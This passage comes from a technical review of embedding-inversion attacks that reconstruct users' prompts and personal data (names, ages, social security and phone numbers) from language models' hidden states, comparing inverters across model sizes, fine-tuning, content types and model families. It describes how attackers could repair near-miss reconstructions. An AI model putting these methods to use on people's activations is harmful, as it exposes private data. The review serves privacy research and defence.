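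Their evidence is a comparison on airline reviews, using activations from after layer 60 of Llama-65B. Their search-based attack put the right token in the right position 88% of the time, compared with 23% for a decoder based on the method of Li, Xu and Song and 15% for one based on logit2text. This measure penalizes decoders heavily for a missing word, because every later word is then out of position. But the decoders' BLEU scores, which are less sensitive to such shifts, were also only 19 and 13, so their reconstructions were poor by either measure.

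The comparison doesn't show that fading is the cause, because it doesn't vary prompt length. Both decoders also come from methods designed to read a single vector, while the search matches the activations at every position. The decoders' low scores could therefore reflect how little information they received or how poorly their designs suited the task.

A decoder-only transformer can keep using a vector supplied only at the start, because every later position can attend to the first one. The 1,438 tokens recovered in *Progressive Cramming* all came from one vector in that position. Blocking attention to this vector in a single early layer sharply reduced accuracy, even though the model was receiving the correct preceding tokens, so the model was evidently still using the vector as the text went on. The errors in imperfectly crammed texts also clustered at the beginning, whereas they should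 appear towards the end if the vector's influence were fading.

So fading isn't inevitable, but it may still affect trained inverters. The crammed vector receives 20% to 60% of the model's attention in some middle layers because it was optimised to control the output. An adapter's pseudo-tokens may have much less influence, especially once the decoder has generated several hundred words.

The T5 inverter's decoder has access to the encoder's output throughout, so the inverter should handle long prompts well if access is the only problem. It scored far better than the decoders in the comparison by Qu and colleagues, although the target models, texts and measures were different. But it still left out whole sentences, so constant access isn't enough.

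A better test would give a decoder the correct preceding tokens and measure its accuracy at each position, with and without the activations. The comparison is needed because later tokens are easier to guess from the text before them. If the activations improved accuracy less at later positions, the decoder would be making less use of them as the text went on. If accuracy fell only when the decoder continued from its own output, the cause would be accumulated errors.

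Training could address accumulated errors directly. *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* first optimises a vector for 40 steps with the correct preceding tokens, then lets the model generate the sentence unaided. If the model fails, it optimises the vector for 20 more steps with the model's own output as the preceding text.

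## Model size, instruction tuning and fine-tuning

Reconstruction involves two language models, the target and the decoder, and the size of either could affect the results. A larger target produces wider hidden states, which may be easier to decode. A larger decoder may be better at decoding them, or only better at guessing the text without them.

### Larger targets

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, twice as many as in the 8B Llama models. Dong and colleagues trained T5 inverters for both sizes on NoRobots and tested them on the 100 longest counselling messages and coding problems. The table gives token F1 for different limits on the length of the training texts. The 8B inverters were trained on hidden states from Llama-3.1 and tested on those from the closely related Llama-3, but this substitution made little difference.

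| Cap in tokens | 8B, counselling | 70B, counselling | 8B, coding | 70B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 78.6 | 55.6 | 40.6 | 28.5 |
| 512 | 63.3 | 90.8 | 31.5 | 60.4 |
| 1,024 | – | 88.7 | – | 55.6 |

With the best cap for each target, the 70B model's prompts were easier to recover, by 12 points on counselling messages and 20 on coding problems. With a cap of 256 tokens, they were much harder to recover. The cap did not change the hidden states, so much of these differences must come from how well the training happened to go. NoRobots is a small collection, and nobody repeated the runs with other random seeds.

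Dong and colleagues suggest that wider states retain more information. Capacity can't be the reason, because even the narrower state can hold far more information than is needed to identify one token. T5-base also works with vectors of 768 numbers, so the projection module has to shrink the states of both models to the same width before passing them to T5. Extra width might still help by keeping a token's identity more separate from everything else in the vector. Multiplying the 70B states by a fixed random matrix that reduces them to 4,096 numbers, then retraining the inverter, would test this. If the advantage remained, width would be an unlikely explanation.

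Dong and colleagues' search-based attack gave a similar result. With the same settings, it reached a token F1 of 88.3 on counselling messages to the 70B model and 78.5 on messages to Llama-3 8B. But the 70B figure has a standard error of five points, and better settings raised the 8B score to 95. They report only one setting for the 70B model, where the search was seven times slower and needed ten times the memory. It is therefore unclear which model is easier to invert, but neither attack suggests that prompts are safer with a larger model.

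### Size or model family?

In the single-vector setting, Zhao and colleagues tested Rep2Text on targets of several sizes and families. They used the same 8B Llama decoder for each of the four targets below, with hidden states from layer 10 and 16-token passages. Gemma-7B is an open model from Google.

| Target | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entity score | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
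| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The 8B Llama was slightly easier to invert than the 3B one on all seven of the paper's measures. The decoder was a copy of the 8B model, which might have favored that target, but the 3B target's ROUGE-1 stayed at 0.46 when the decoder was a copy of the 3B model instead. So model size may have a real but small effect.

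The differences between families are larger. Mistral-7B beat the slightly bigger Llama by 0.04 on ROUGE-1 and 0.07 on ROUGE-2, while Gemma-7B had much lower entity and topic scores than a Llama less than half its size. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Mistral's representations are richer and therefore leak more.

The tokenizers may account for some of Mistral's lead. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a quarter the size of Llama-3's, so it splits English into more tokens. If the 16 tokens were counted with each target's own tokenizer, Mistral's passages contained fewer words, and shorter passages are easier to reconstruct. Between 8 and 16 tokens, Rep2Text's ROUGE-1 fell by roughly 0.015 per token, so a passage two tokens shorter would score about 0.03 higher, which is most of Mistral's lead on that measure.

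The AVPO experiments avoid this problem because Zhao and colleagues used Llama's tokenizer to limit the length of the texts for all targets. With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, and before any training with rewards, the overall question-answering score was 0.29 for hidden states from Qwen3-4B, 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.41 for Mistral-Small-24B. After one round of preference training, the scores were 0.37, 0.47 and 0.50. The scores rise with the size of the target, but the targets also come from different families, and Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B at only one layer while they chose the best of six for the other two. The order of the two larger targets also reverses with a 0.6B decoder, where the supervised inverter scored 0.348 on the 8B model's states and 0.325 on the 24B model's.

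In a related experiment, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025, *GPT, But Backwards*) compared models of different sizes within the same family. They used a search that needs the model's weights to recover inputs from its next-token scores, which the model computes from the last token's final hidden state. The inputs were random tokens, so a prior over natural text could not help. Exact recovery of six-token inputs fell from 76% for GPT-2 with 85 million parameters to 71% for GPT-2 with 1.5 billion, and from 35% for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to 14% for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion.

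A nearly 18-fold increase in size hardly changed how difficult GPT-2 was to invert, and a six-fold increase made Qwen harder to invert. Skapars and colleagues conclude that input length and vocabulary size matter more than parameter count. Their evidence is strong for length but weaker for vocabulary, because only the two Qwen models have the larger vocabulary (about 152,000 tokens against GPT-2's 50,000), and they differ from GPT-2 in many other ways. They also gave every model the same number of search steps, and a large model may need more, a limitation that wouldn't apply to a trained inverter.

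### Larger decoders

Replacing Rep2Text's 8B Llama decoder with a 3B one made almost no difference. With Mistral-7B as the target, ROUGE-1 stayed at 0.52 and the entity score fell from 0.76 to 0.74. With the 3B Llama as the target, the smaller decoder did slightly better on ROUGE-2 and slightly worse on entities.

Zhao and colleagues take the success of these mixed pairs as support for the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow. The support is weak because they trained a new adapter for every pair, and such an adapter could probably learn to translate between quite different representations.

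Decoder size mattered more in the AVPO experiments. The table gives overall scores before reward training, after one round, and after the fourth or fifth round, whichever did better on validation texts.

| Target | Decoder | Supervised | One round | Selected round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.348 | 0.409 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 |
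| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.325 | 0.410 | 0.520 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 |

In the supervised column, a larger decoder always does better. The 8B decoder for Llama's states is a copy of the target, which could have helped it, but Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-24B decoded Llama's states better than the copy did, both before reward training and after one round. The UAV reader showed the same pattern with Llama as its target, scoring 0.374 with the 0.6B decoder, 0.439 with the 4B and 0.492 with the 8B.

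Reward training then narrows the gap between larger and smaller decoders. On Llama's states, the 8B decoder's lead over the 4B one shrinks from 0.069 to 0.039 after one round, and by the fourth round the 4B decoder is ahead by 0.016. On Mistral's states, even the 0.6B decoder ends up scoring higher than the supervised 24B decoder, which is 40 times its size. Evidently, a smaller decoder can learn much of what gives a larger one its initial advantage when trained with a better objective.

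Several differences could explain why Rep2Text's decoders performed alike. Both belong to the Llama family, their sizes span a much narrower range than AVPO's, and they stayed frozen, so the larger decoder could not use its extra capacity to adapt. AVPO trains its decoders with LoRA, but the larger ones memorised training texts more readily and were more sensitive to the training settings. Careful tuning may therefore improve the 24B decoder more than its final score suggests.

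None of these scores shows whether larger decoders extract more information from the hidden state or only guess better. Anchor F1 also rose with decoder size before reward training, but a larger model's wider knowledge can raise that too. Zhao and colleagues ran a control once for Rep2Text, retraining the decoder on shuffled hidden states. Repeating this for each decoder size would give a baseline for each. If the baseline rose as fast as the score, the improvement would come from the larger decoder's knowledge.

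### Fine-tuning

Models often behave differently on texts they were trained on, and attackers can exploit this to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* tests whether it also makes those texts easier to reconstruct. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-7B for about four passes over a collection of financial texts, then applied nearest-embedding lookup to hidden states for the same collection. The token F1 scores before and after fine-tuning were:

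| Layer | ChatGLM-6B before | ChatGLM-6B after | Llama2-7B before | Llama2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.46 | 96.41 | 73.44 | 73.43 |
| 10 | 93.94 | 94.36 | 65.39 | 64.02 |
| 15 | 91.23 | 90.28 | 61.73 | 59.99 |
| 20 | 60.68 | 67.30 | 53.50 | 53.78 |
| 25 | 51.78 | 52.72 | 39.30 | 39.53 |
| Last | 40.23 | 50.34 | 16.67 | 4.67 |

Up to layer 15, no score changes by more than two points. This fits the assumption Dai and colleagues relied on when they applied an inverter trained on a public model to a fine-tuned version of that model. At the last layer, ChatGLM's score rises by ten points and Llama2's falls by twelve.

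The paper attributes the contrast partly to architecture, but the LoRA matrices were also in different layers, the feed-forward layers in ChatGLM and the attention layers in Llama2. Putting them in the same type of layer in both models would have been a fairer test.

Fine-tuning may also have changed what Llama2's last layer predicts. The collection is for sentiment analysis, where the answer is a label such as "positive". If training taught the model to produce only labels, the final states at many positions might predict a label instead of a word from the text. Consistent with this explanation, the score of the paper's other untrained method, which passes hidden states through the model's output layer, also fell sharply at Llama2's last layer, from 23.0 to 4.8.

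Such a change might not affect a trained inverter. Unlike lookup, it can learn any consistent relation between hidden states and tokens, if it is trained on the fine-tuned model. The drop from 17 to 5 and ChatGLM's gain therefore don't show that fine-tuning changed how much of the text can be recovered from the hidden states.

Dong and colleagues compared Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a related model trained much more on code. The search-based attack exactly recovered 13% of long coding prompts from the first model and 64% from the second. The percentages and their standard errors fit 4 prompts out of 31 and 32 out of 50, so the two models may not have been tested on the same prompts. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The attack got about one token in 90 wrong on the first model and about one in 500 on the second.

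Dong and colleagues asked whether a model that knows more about code would leak more of it, and they interpret the result as showing that it does. But the Coder model might be easier to invert on any kind of text. Running the same attack on counselling messages would test this. The result is also weak evidence about trained inverters, because a search succeeds when its gradients lead smoothly to the right embeddings, and a trained inverter uses no gradients from the target.

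### Attention biases in Qwen

Both Qwen models were also easier to invert than Llama-3 8B, whose best token F1 on coding prompts was 94.5. This surprised Dong and colleagues, since the models have similar widths and about the same number of parameters up to the middle layer. They suspect a detail of the attention layers. Attention computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector $h$, and Qwen2.5 adds a learned constant, or bias, to each:

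$$q = W_q h + b_q, \qquad k = W_k h + b_k, \qquad v = W_v h + b_v$$

Llama-3 leaves out the three biases. Dong and colleagues suggest that these biases amplify features in the hidden states and so make inversion easier. They didn't test the idea, because doing so would require pre-training a Llama with biases.

The value bias is an unlikely cause. The weights $\alpha_j$ that an attention head gives to the different positions add up to 1, so

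$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,(W_v h_j + b_v) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, W_v h_j + b_v$$

The bias adds the same vector to the head's output for every text, so it can't help distinguish one text from another. The query and key biases could have an effect. If we ignore positional encoding, the score for how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ includes the term $b_q \cdot W_k h_j$, which depends only on the token being attended to. A head can use this term to favor certain tokens wherever they occur, which might make those tokens easier to recover.

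The comparison with the Coder model counts against the hypothesis, or at least shows that it isn't needed. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder have the same architecture, including biases, yet exact match differed by 51 points. Training alone can evidently change how well a search works, but Dong and colleagues assumed that the difference between Qwen and Llama was unrelated to training data. The embedding table could also explain that difference. Their search ends in a lookup, so it tolerates larger errors in a model whose embeddings are further apart. That would help the search without making the hidden states easier for a trained inverter to decode.

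A simple first test would be to run the same search on Qwen3, which no longer has these biases. Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in other ways too, but if it were just as easy to invert, the biases would be an unlikely explanation.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions

A base model is trained only to continue text, so after an unfinished sentence it mainly needs to predict the next word. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests, which could change what the last hidden state contains. Because an instruction-tuned model has to begin an answer right after a request, its last state may hold more information about what the user wants.

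Trained inverters provide no direct evidence on the effect of instruction tuning. The Rep2Text results above come from base models, while AVPO, Dong and colleagues, and Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues all targeted instruction-tuned models. None of them compared a base model with its own instruction-tuned version. Comparing Rep2Text's results for Llama-3.1-8B with AVPO's doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the two experiments differ in many other ways. The LoRA experiment has no base version either, because its Llama2 model was already a chat model before fine-tuning.

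Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version would make a good test of instruction tuning, since they share an architecture, a tokenizer and a vector width. The decoder should come from another family, such as Qwen, because a copy of either target could work better on that target. Each target would need its own inverter, trained on the same texts with the same settings. The texts should include ordinary prose and requests, since instruction tuning may affect these two kinds of text differently.

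Testing the Instruct model with and without chat markers would separate the effect of the chat format from that of instruction tuning. In normal use, software surrounds a request with these markers to show where the user's turn ends and the answer begins, so the last token is a marker, not a word. Its embedding is the same for every request, so any information its hidden state contains about the text must have arrived through attention.

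Testing two targets at three layers with three random seeds would require 18 inverters, or 36 with a shuffled-state control for each. An AVPO inverter takes about 12 GPU-hours of supervised training, so the whole test would need roughly 430 GPU-hours, about a seventh of what Zhao and colleagues used for their experiments. Repeating the test across the Qwen2.5 family, which has base and instruction-tuned versions from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, would also measure the effect of target size within one model family.

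## Which content survives: topic, structure, names and numbers

The kind of content affects an inverter's scores far more than the choice of target model or decoder, which often changes them by only a few points. From a single hidden state, some methods almost always recover a patient's sex but almost never recover the patient's name.

### From the subject down to the exact name

In the single-vector setting, reconstructions lose detail in a fairly regular order. They usually keep the topic. They are somewhat less likely to keep the sentence pattern and the type of person or thing mentioned, and even less likely to keep the exact words. Exact names, dates and quantities are the hardest to recover.

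The Rep2Text averages of Zhao and colleagues fit this order. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fall from 0.91 for topic and 0.74 for entities to 0.66 for structure and 0.48 for ROUGE-1. These measures use different scales, so the gaps between them mean little, and with Gemma-7B as the target the structure score was higher than the entity score. The published reconstructions are better evidence, because a reader can see exactly what changed:

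| Source | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 1825 in Wales | 1840 in Wales |
| 2017 NCAA Division I Softball Tournament | 2018 NCAA Division I Women's Soccer Tournament |
| Rob James (singer) | Mark Jones (singer) |
| Alessandro Guiccioli (March 5, 1843 – October 3, 1922) | Gustave de Beaumont (March 1, 1840 – March 2, 1921) |

The name Rob James appears three times in a 16-token passage, and the reconstruction replaces it with Mark Jones each time. The hidden state apparently encoded that the passage repeats one man's name and that he is a singer, but not the name itself.

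The reconstructed years are wrong but close to the originals. In the last row, the decoder can't have taken the dates from its knowledge of the man it named, because the real Gustave de Beaumont, a French writer, lived from 1802 to 1866. The dates must have come mainly from the hidden state, which suggests that a state can hold a number's approximate value even when the exact value is lost. But these are only a few examples, and the researchers chose them.

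### Harmful requests and patient summaries

The most detailed results by type of content come from the AVPO experiments, in which Zhao and colleagues tested inverters on two kinds of text that the inverters had not been trained on. The first is a set of 250 harmful requests averaging 16 tokens, with 25 in each of ten categories such as fraud and malware. The second is a set of 250 one-sentence patient summaries averaging 31 tokens, which Qwen3-32B generated from medical examinees' notes about fictitious patients. Each summary gives the patient's name, age, sex and main complaint, in that order, and 187 end with a further finding, such as a medication or another symptom.

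Every method read one last-token state from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers on intent, category, complaint and finding, while fixed rules checked name, age and sex. The last two columns give the answering model's scores with no text and with the original text.

| | UAV | Activation Oracles | LatentQA | AVPO, supervised | AVPO, four rounds | No text | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
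| Intent of request | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Category of harm | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Sex | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Main complaint | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Age, within two years | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Further finding | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
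| Correct name | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented name | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Broad facts again survive better than specific ones. In one case, a user asked for a podcast script arguing that women are inferior to men, and the supervised inverter produced a request for a blog post about wanting to be a white supremacist. The output kept the request for persuasive writing that demeans a group but changed the group, and its intent score was 0.

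No method named more than 9% of patients correctly, even though a first name or a surname was enough and long surnames could have up to two wrong letters. The 9% may be partly luck. The summaries describe only ten patients, with 25 summaries each, and at least one summary calls its patient Mr. Smith. UAV and LatentQA both answered "Ms. Smith" for a patient called Montgomery. If they often guess Smith, they could be right about one patient in ten without learning any name from the hidden state. The no-text column doesn't correct for this, because the answering model gives no name when it has nothing to read.

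With only ten patients, small differences in the clinical rows are also unreliable. The judge graded findings inconsistently. For Ms. Montgomery, it gave the answer "irregular menses" 0.25 and "irregular menstrual bleeding" full marks, though they mean nearly the same thing.

Distance from the last token can't be the main reason some kinds of content are recovered better than others. It might make names hard to recover, since they come at the start of each summary. But findings come at the end, and every method scored much lower on them than on the main complaint.

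### Missing names and invented names

The three question-answering readers invented a name in 87% to 99% of cases, while the two inverters did so in 6% to 10%. When UAV gave a name, the name was correct about one time in twelve. After four rounds of preference training, the names AVPO gave were correct about one time in four, but it gave a name for only about 32 summaries.

Omitting a detail is usually a safer error than inventing one. A reader who sees "a 45 year old woman" knows that the patient's identity is still unknown, but one who believes "Ms. Smith" will connect Ms. Montgomery's symptoms with another person. In interpretability research, an invented name becomes a false claim about what the model has represented. Omissions can also mislead if someone assumes that a fact missing from the reconstruction was missing from the source, but a gap, unlike a false name, gives a careful reader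 a reason to look further.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in two ways. First, the count of invented names includes initials and placeholders. In two of the three published clinical examples, Activation Oracles answered "NAME_1", a tag that replaces names in one of the training collections and is clearly not a real name. Second, the readers trained only on questions that had an answer, so they had little chance to learn that a name might be absent, whereas AVPO's answering model can reply that the reconstruction mentions no name. Adding unanswerable questions to the readers' training might remove much of the gap.

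The test counted only names, so the low rates don't show that inverters rarely invent details. Mr. Smith's summary is about sharp chest pain, but the supervised inverter's reconstruction included a sore throat, a fever and a swollen lymph node. After preference training, the reconstruction still included the fever and added a past tuberculosis vaccination.

### An intact clinical note

Rep2Text at first seems to contradict these results. Although its adapter was trained only on Wikipedia, it recovered the full note "A. Rogers, 71, admitted for pneumonia, stable vitals", with some stray web-address characters around it.

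GPT-4.1-mini generated this note and 99 others, each of up to 12 words. Zhao and colleagues published six of them, chosen to show different levels of success. For "Karen J., 41, migraine recurrent", the inverter produced "Kaplan, M., 41, migraine recurrent", with the wrong name but the right age and illness. For a note about an agitated 80-year-old man with dementia, it produced "A 70-year-old man with a history of dementia". For "Pt denies pain, tolerating diet", it only repeated "2.5 kg".

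Across all 100 notes, the average was 0.28 for entities and 0.57 for topic, and about 13% of the notes did better than the average Wikipedia passage. A perfect example is compatible with these averages, since even if 13 notes had full marks for entities, the other 87 would need to average only about 0.17. The Rogers note shows that one state can expose a whole record, but the averages show that this is uncommon. An attacker would also struggle to tell which records to trust, since "Kaplan" looks as believable as "Rogers".

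Names may have survived more often in the Rep2Text test than in the AVPO test because the notes were about half as long. The choice of layer may also have helped, since Rep2Text read layer 10, close to where its entity score peaks, while AVPO read the final layer. Nobody has run both methods on the same notes.

### Personal data with one hidden state per token

In the per-token setting, every piece of a name or number has its own hidden state. The artificial records of Dai and colleagues show how exact recovery varies across nine kinds of personal detail:

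| Detail | Typical form | GPT2-XL | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 8 digits | 100% | 95% |
| Job | 1–3 words | 97% | 89% |
| Social security number | 9 digits | 76% | 38% |
| Home address | Street, city, state, postcode | 56% | 41% |
| Email address | Name, digits, provider | 55% | 42% |
| Phone number | 10 digits | 25% | 16% |
| Fax number | 14 digits | 25% | 20% |
| Bitcoin address | About 34 characters | 22% | 3% |
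| UUID (a random identifier) | 32 characters | 17% | 10% |

These rates are far higher than those from prompting the fine-tuned models for their training data. When Dai and colleagues prompted each model with a person's other details, it gave the right phone number at most 1% of the time and the right email address at most 18% of the time.

Length explains only part of the order. A social security number is just one digit shorter than a phone number, yet the GPT2-XL inverter recovered it three times as often. If errors were independent, a 25% success rate on ten-digit phone numbers would mean that each digit was right about 87% of the time. The same calculation gives about 95% for each character of a UUID, so phone number digits were apparently harder to recover than the characters of a random code.

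The tokenizer may be responsible. GPT-2 has a single token for most three-digit groups, and each one is rare in the Wikipedia text used to train the inverter. A phone number has two of these groups before its last four digits, while a social security number has only one. A UUID mixes letters and digits, so it splits into shorter, more common tokens.

Errors in numbers are also hard to spot. Two social security numbers in the published examples began with 757 and 758, and the inverter wrote 755 for both. A reader can see that "parber" is a mistake for "barber", but 755 looks as plausible as the correct digits.

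Even so, an attacker can often use a reconstruction that is slightly wrong. Słowikowski and Majewski argue that exact-match rates understate the privacy risk, because an imperfect reconstruction may still reveal names, medical terms or financial figures. If one digit of a ten-digit phone number is wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, there are only 90 possible corrections. Real Bitcoin addresses are easier to repair than their length suggests, because they contain a checksum, a built-in test for typing errors. An attacker could try every single-character change, of which there are fewer than 2,000, and keep the one that passes.

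Dai and colleagues did not score the recovery of people's names. In their examples, "Simona" and "Aileen" came back intact, while "Sharon" became "Shar". Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, measured name recovery in 32-token Wikipedia passages that they ran through GPT-2. Their attacks combine a simple trained inverter that proposes tokens with a search that checks them against the observed activations. When a defence blended each activation with a decoy, the attacks recovered 83% to 91% of all tokens but only 48% to 66% of 716 names.

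That gap could exist even if the tokens in names are no harder to recover than others, because a name counts as recovered only if all its tokens are right. If names averaged four tokens and their tokens were as easy to recover as any others, the expected range would be 47% to 68%, almost exactly what Politis and Pappas found. If the names were shorter on average, their tokens must have been harder to recover than most.

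### Near-synonyms and code

Inverters that end in a lookup typically make near-synonym errors, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", which often leave ordinary text easy to follow. For a name or number, the nearest alternative is likely to be another name or number, which loses the information that mattered. A reconstruction with a given token accuracy can therefore preserve most of a story and still get the identifying details wrong.

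Some experiments reconstructed coding prompts less accurately than other text. On the longest prompts, the token F1 of Dong and colleagues' T5 inverter was about half as high on coding problems as on counselling messages. The gap was much smaller for their search-based attack, which had best scores of 97 to 98 on two medical collections and 92 to 95 on two coding collections. The additional errors were mostly in the written descriptions of the problems rather than in the code.

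The search uses no training texts, so the comparison suggests that the T5 inverter's trouble came mainly from its training data, which contained few prompts of this kind. Politis and Pappas provide further support. They used a linear inverter, which maps each GPT-2 activation to an approximate embedding with one matrix and then looks up the nearest token. It appears to have been fitted to sample text of each kind, and it did about equally well on code and Wikipedia:

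| Text | Always guessing the commonest token | Linear inverter |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 20.3% | 64.9% |
| Wikipedia | 2.6% | 63.3% |
| Artificial clinical notes | 6.3% | 100% |

Code is more repetitive, so guessing already recovers a fifth of its tokens. The inverter's gain over guessing equals 56% of the tokens that guessing misses for code and 62% for Wikipedia. Code may be slightly harder, but the difference is much smaller than in the T5 results.

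The perfect score on clinical notes is weak evidence about medical text in general, because Politis and Pappas generated the notes from templates. They warn that the result doesn't measure recovery from real clinical records.

### Why names and numbers are lost

One likely reason is that exact details take more information to specify. Choosing between two sexes takes at most one bit, and choosing among ten equally common categories of harm takes 3.3. An exact date within a known century takes about 15 bits, and a random ten-digit phone number takes 33. Judging by the training losses in Rep2Text's shuffled-state experiment, one hidden state gave the inverter about 40 bits of usable information on a 16-token passage. A phone number would use up most of that, leaving little for the rest of the text. In the per-token setting, each state only has to identify one token, which takes at most 17 bits,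 so exact details are much less demanding.

This explanation fits most of the clinical results, but it doesn't determine which details a state keeps. A state may keep the details that help predict the next token. After a patient summary, the next sentence may well begin with "He" or "She", so the patient's sex is useful more often than the exact surname. The summaries also tend to repeat the patient's sex, in a title such as "Mr." and again in "male", which makes it easier to retain.

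InversionView offers some indirect support, because the name-copying head in GPT-2 Small identified the recipient when the next word was a name. But that head is only one part of a small model, and the Rob James passage shows that repeating a name doesn't guarantee that it survives.

Rare tokens are a separate problem in both settings. An unusual surname or digit group appears rarely in an inverter's training data, so the inverter outputs it over a common alternative only when the evidence for it is strong. "Mark Jones", "Ms. Smith" and an age of 45 in place of 44 all look like errors of this kind. There is more direct evidence of the problem in the per-token setting, where adding examples of missing tokens greatly improved Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifier.

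Nobody has tested these explanations against each other in the single-vector setting. One test would be to invert the same patient summaries with and without "The patient's name is" added at the end. With those words added, the target model would need the name to predict the next token. If common and rare names both became much easier to recover, that would favour the next-token explanation. If only common names did, the inverter's lack of practice with rare names would be the more likely cause of the remaining errors.

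## Using an inverter on other models, layers, domains and languages

An inverter recovers rare names badly because they seldom appear in its training data. A new target model or an unfamiliar kind of text can differ from that data much more. Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different things. In cross-family decoding, a decoder from one model family reads another family's hidden states through an adapter trained for that pair. In unchanged reuse, a finished inverter runs on a model or a kind of text that it wasn't trained on. In few-shot alignment, researchers use a small set of examples to connect a finished inverter to a new model.

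The three approaches require very different things of an attacker. Cross-family decoding has so far used hundreds of thousands of training texts for each new target, whereas reusing an inverter unchanged needs none.

### Reading another family's states

Several of the single-vector results above used a decoder from a different model family than the target. Rep2Text read Mistral and Gemma states with a Llama decoder, and after reward training, AVPO's Qwen3-4B decoder did better than copies of the target models used as decoders. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* goes furthest, using one Qwen3-4B decoder for targets from three other families. The scores below measure how well it answers questions about the source text.

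| Target | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.266 | 0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.299 | 0.377 |

With 1,500 test questions, the small differences among the Llama and Gemma targets could be due to chance. The results were largely similar when each target served as its own decoder instead.

Researchers can save memory and compute by storing a target's activations once, then training a small decoder without keeping the target loaded. Replacing a 12-billion-parameter decoder with the 4-billion-parameter one cut training from about 34 GPU-hours per pass over the data to 14.

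The decoder in the table is only partly shared, because every target had its own adapter and LoRA matrices. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also tests a stricter form of sharing, which freezes the LoRA matrices learned with one target and trains only a new adapter for the next. This lowered ROUGE-L from 0.274 to 0.257 for Llama states and made almost no difference for Qwen states (0.254 against 0.260).

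The frozen matrices probably transfer well because they contain little that is specific to a target. Even when the decoder was given no activation, they helped it answer questions about tone or topic, but helped much less with questions about facts. They seem to have learned how to answer this kind of question, while the adapter learned to read the states. Each new adapter was trained from scratch on the full training data and worked for only one layer of one target.

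### Does this support the platonic representation hypothesis?

Zhao and colleagues cite Rep2Text's success with mixed pairs as support for the platonic representation hypothesis, the 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that models' representations become more alike with scale.

A thought experiment shows why a newly trained adapter is poor evidence for this. Suppose someone multiplied all the target's hidden states by an invertible matrix $A$ before the adapter received them. $A$ could stretch some directions and shrink others, so that texts with similar states ended up far apart. The adapter's first matrix, $W_1$, could simply learn to undo this:

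$$(W_1 A^{-1})(A h) = W_1 h$$

Apart from the effects of normalisation, the adapter's two-layer network would then work as before, so its success doesn't depend on the target and decoder arranging texts in similar ways. Rep2Text's adapter also passes on a copy of the state, and $A$ would alter that copy. But when Mistral is the target, the copy is already in a form that the Llama decoder never trained on, and Mistral was still the easiest of the four targets to invert.

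A better test would restrict the adapter much more, for example by allowing only a rotation, or by fitting it to so few examples that it could succeed only if the two spaces already matched closely. If the hypothesis is right, the spaces of larger models should also match more closely, so the test should include pairs of models of several sizes.

### Why an inverter can work on a close relative

Two models trained from different random weights have no reason to use the same coordinates for their hidden states. Let $R$ be a rotation. Suppose we rotate every vector in a model's residual stream, and replace each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^{\top}$. Then

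$$(W R^{\top})(R h) = W h$$

so every layer computes what it did before. (Llama's normalisation doesn't prevent this, because rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged and the learned scaling factors can move into $W$.) The rotated model makes exactly the same predictions, but an inverter trained on the original states would receive nonsense.

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, so its hidden states start in its parent's coordinates. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and nothing in it favors rotating the states. Dong and colleagues used this to identify a target model's ancestry. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild the states of one base model. These networks rebuilt the states of most descendants well and those of unrelated models badly, which let the researchers classify targets almost perfectly.

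Dong and colleagues also ran their T5 inverter, trained on Llama-3.1 states, on Llama-3 without changing it. Its scores stayed close to those on Llama-3.1. The same change of model affected their search-based attack much more. The table gives token F1 for both attacks at the middle layer. "Adjusted" means that the attacker first fine-tuned Llama-3 to imitate the target's states.

| Attack | Target | Counselling | Coding |
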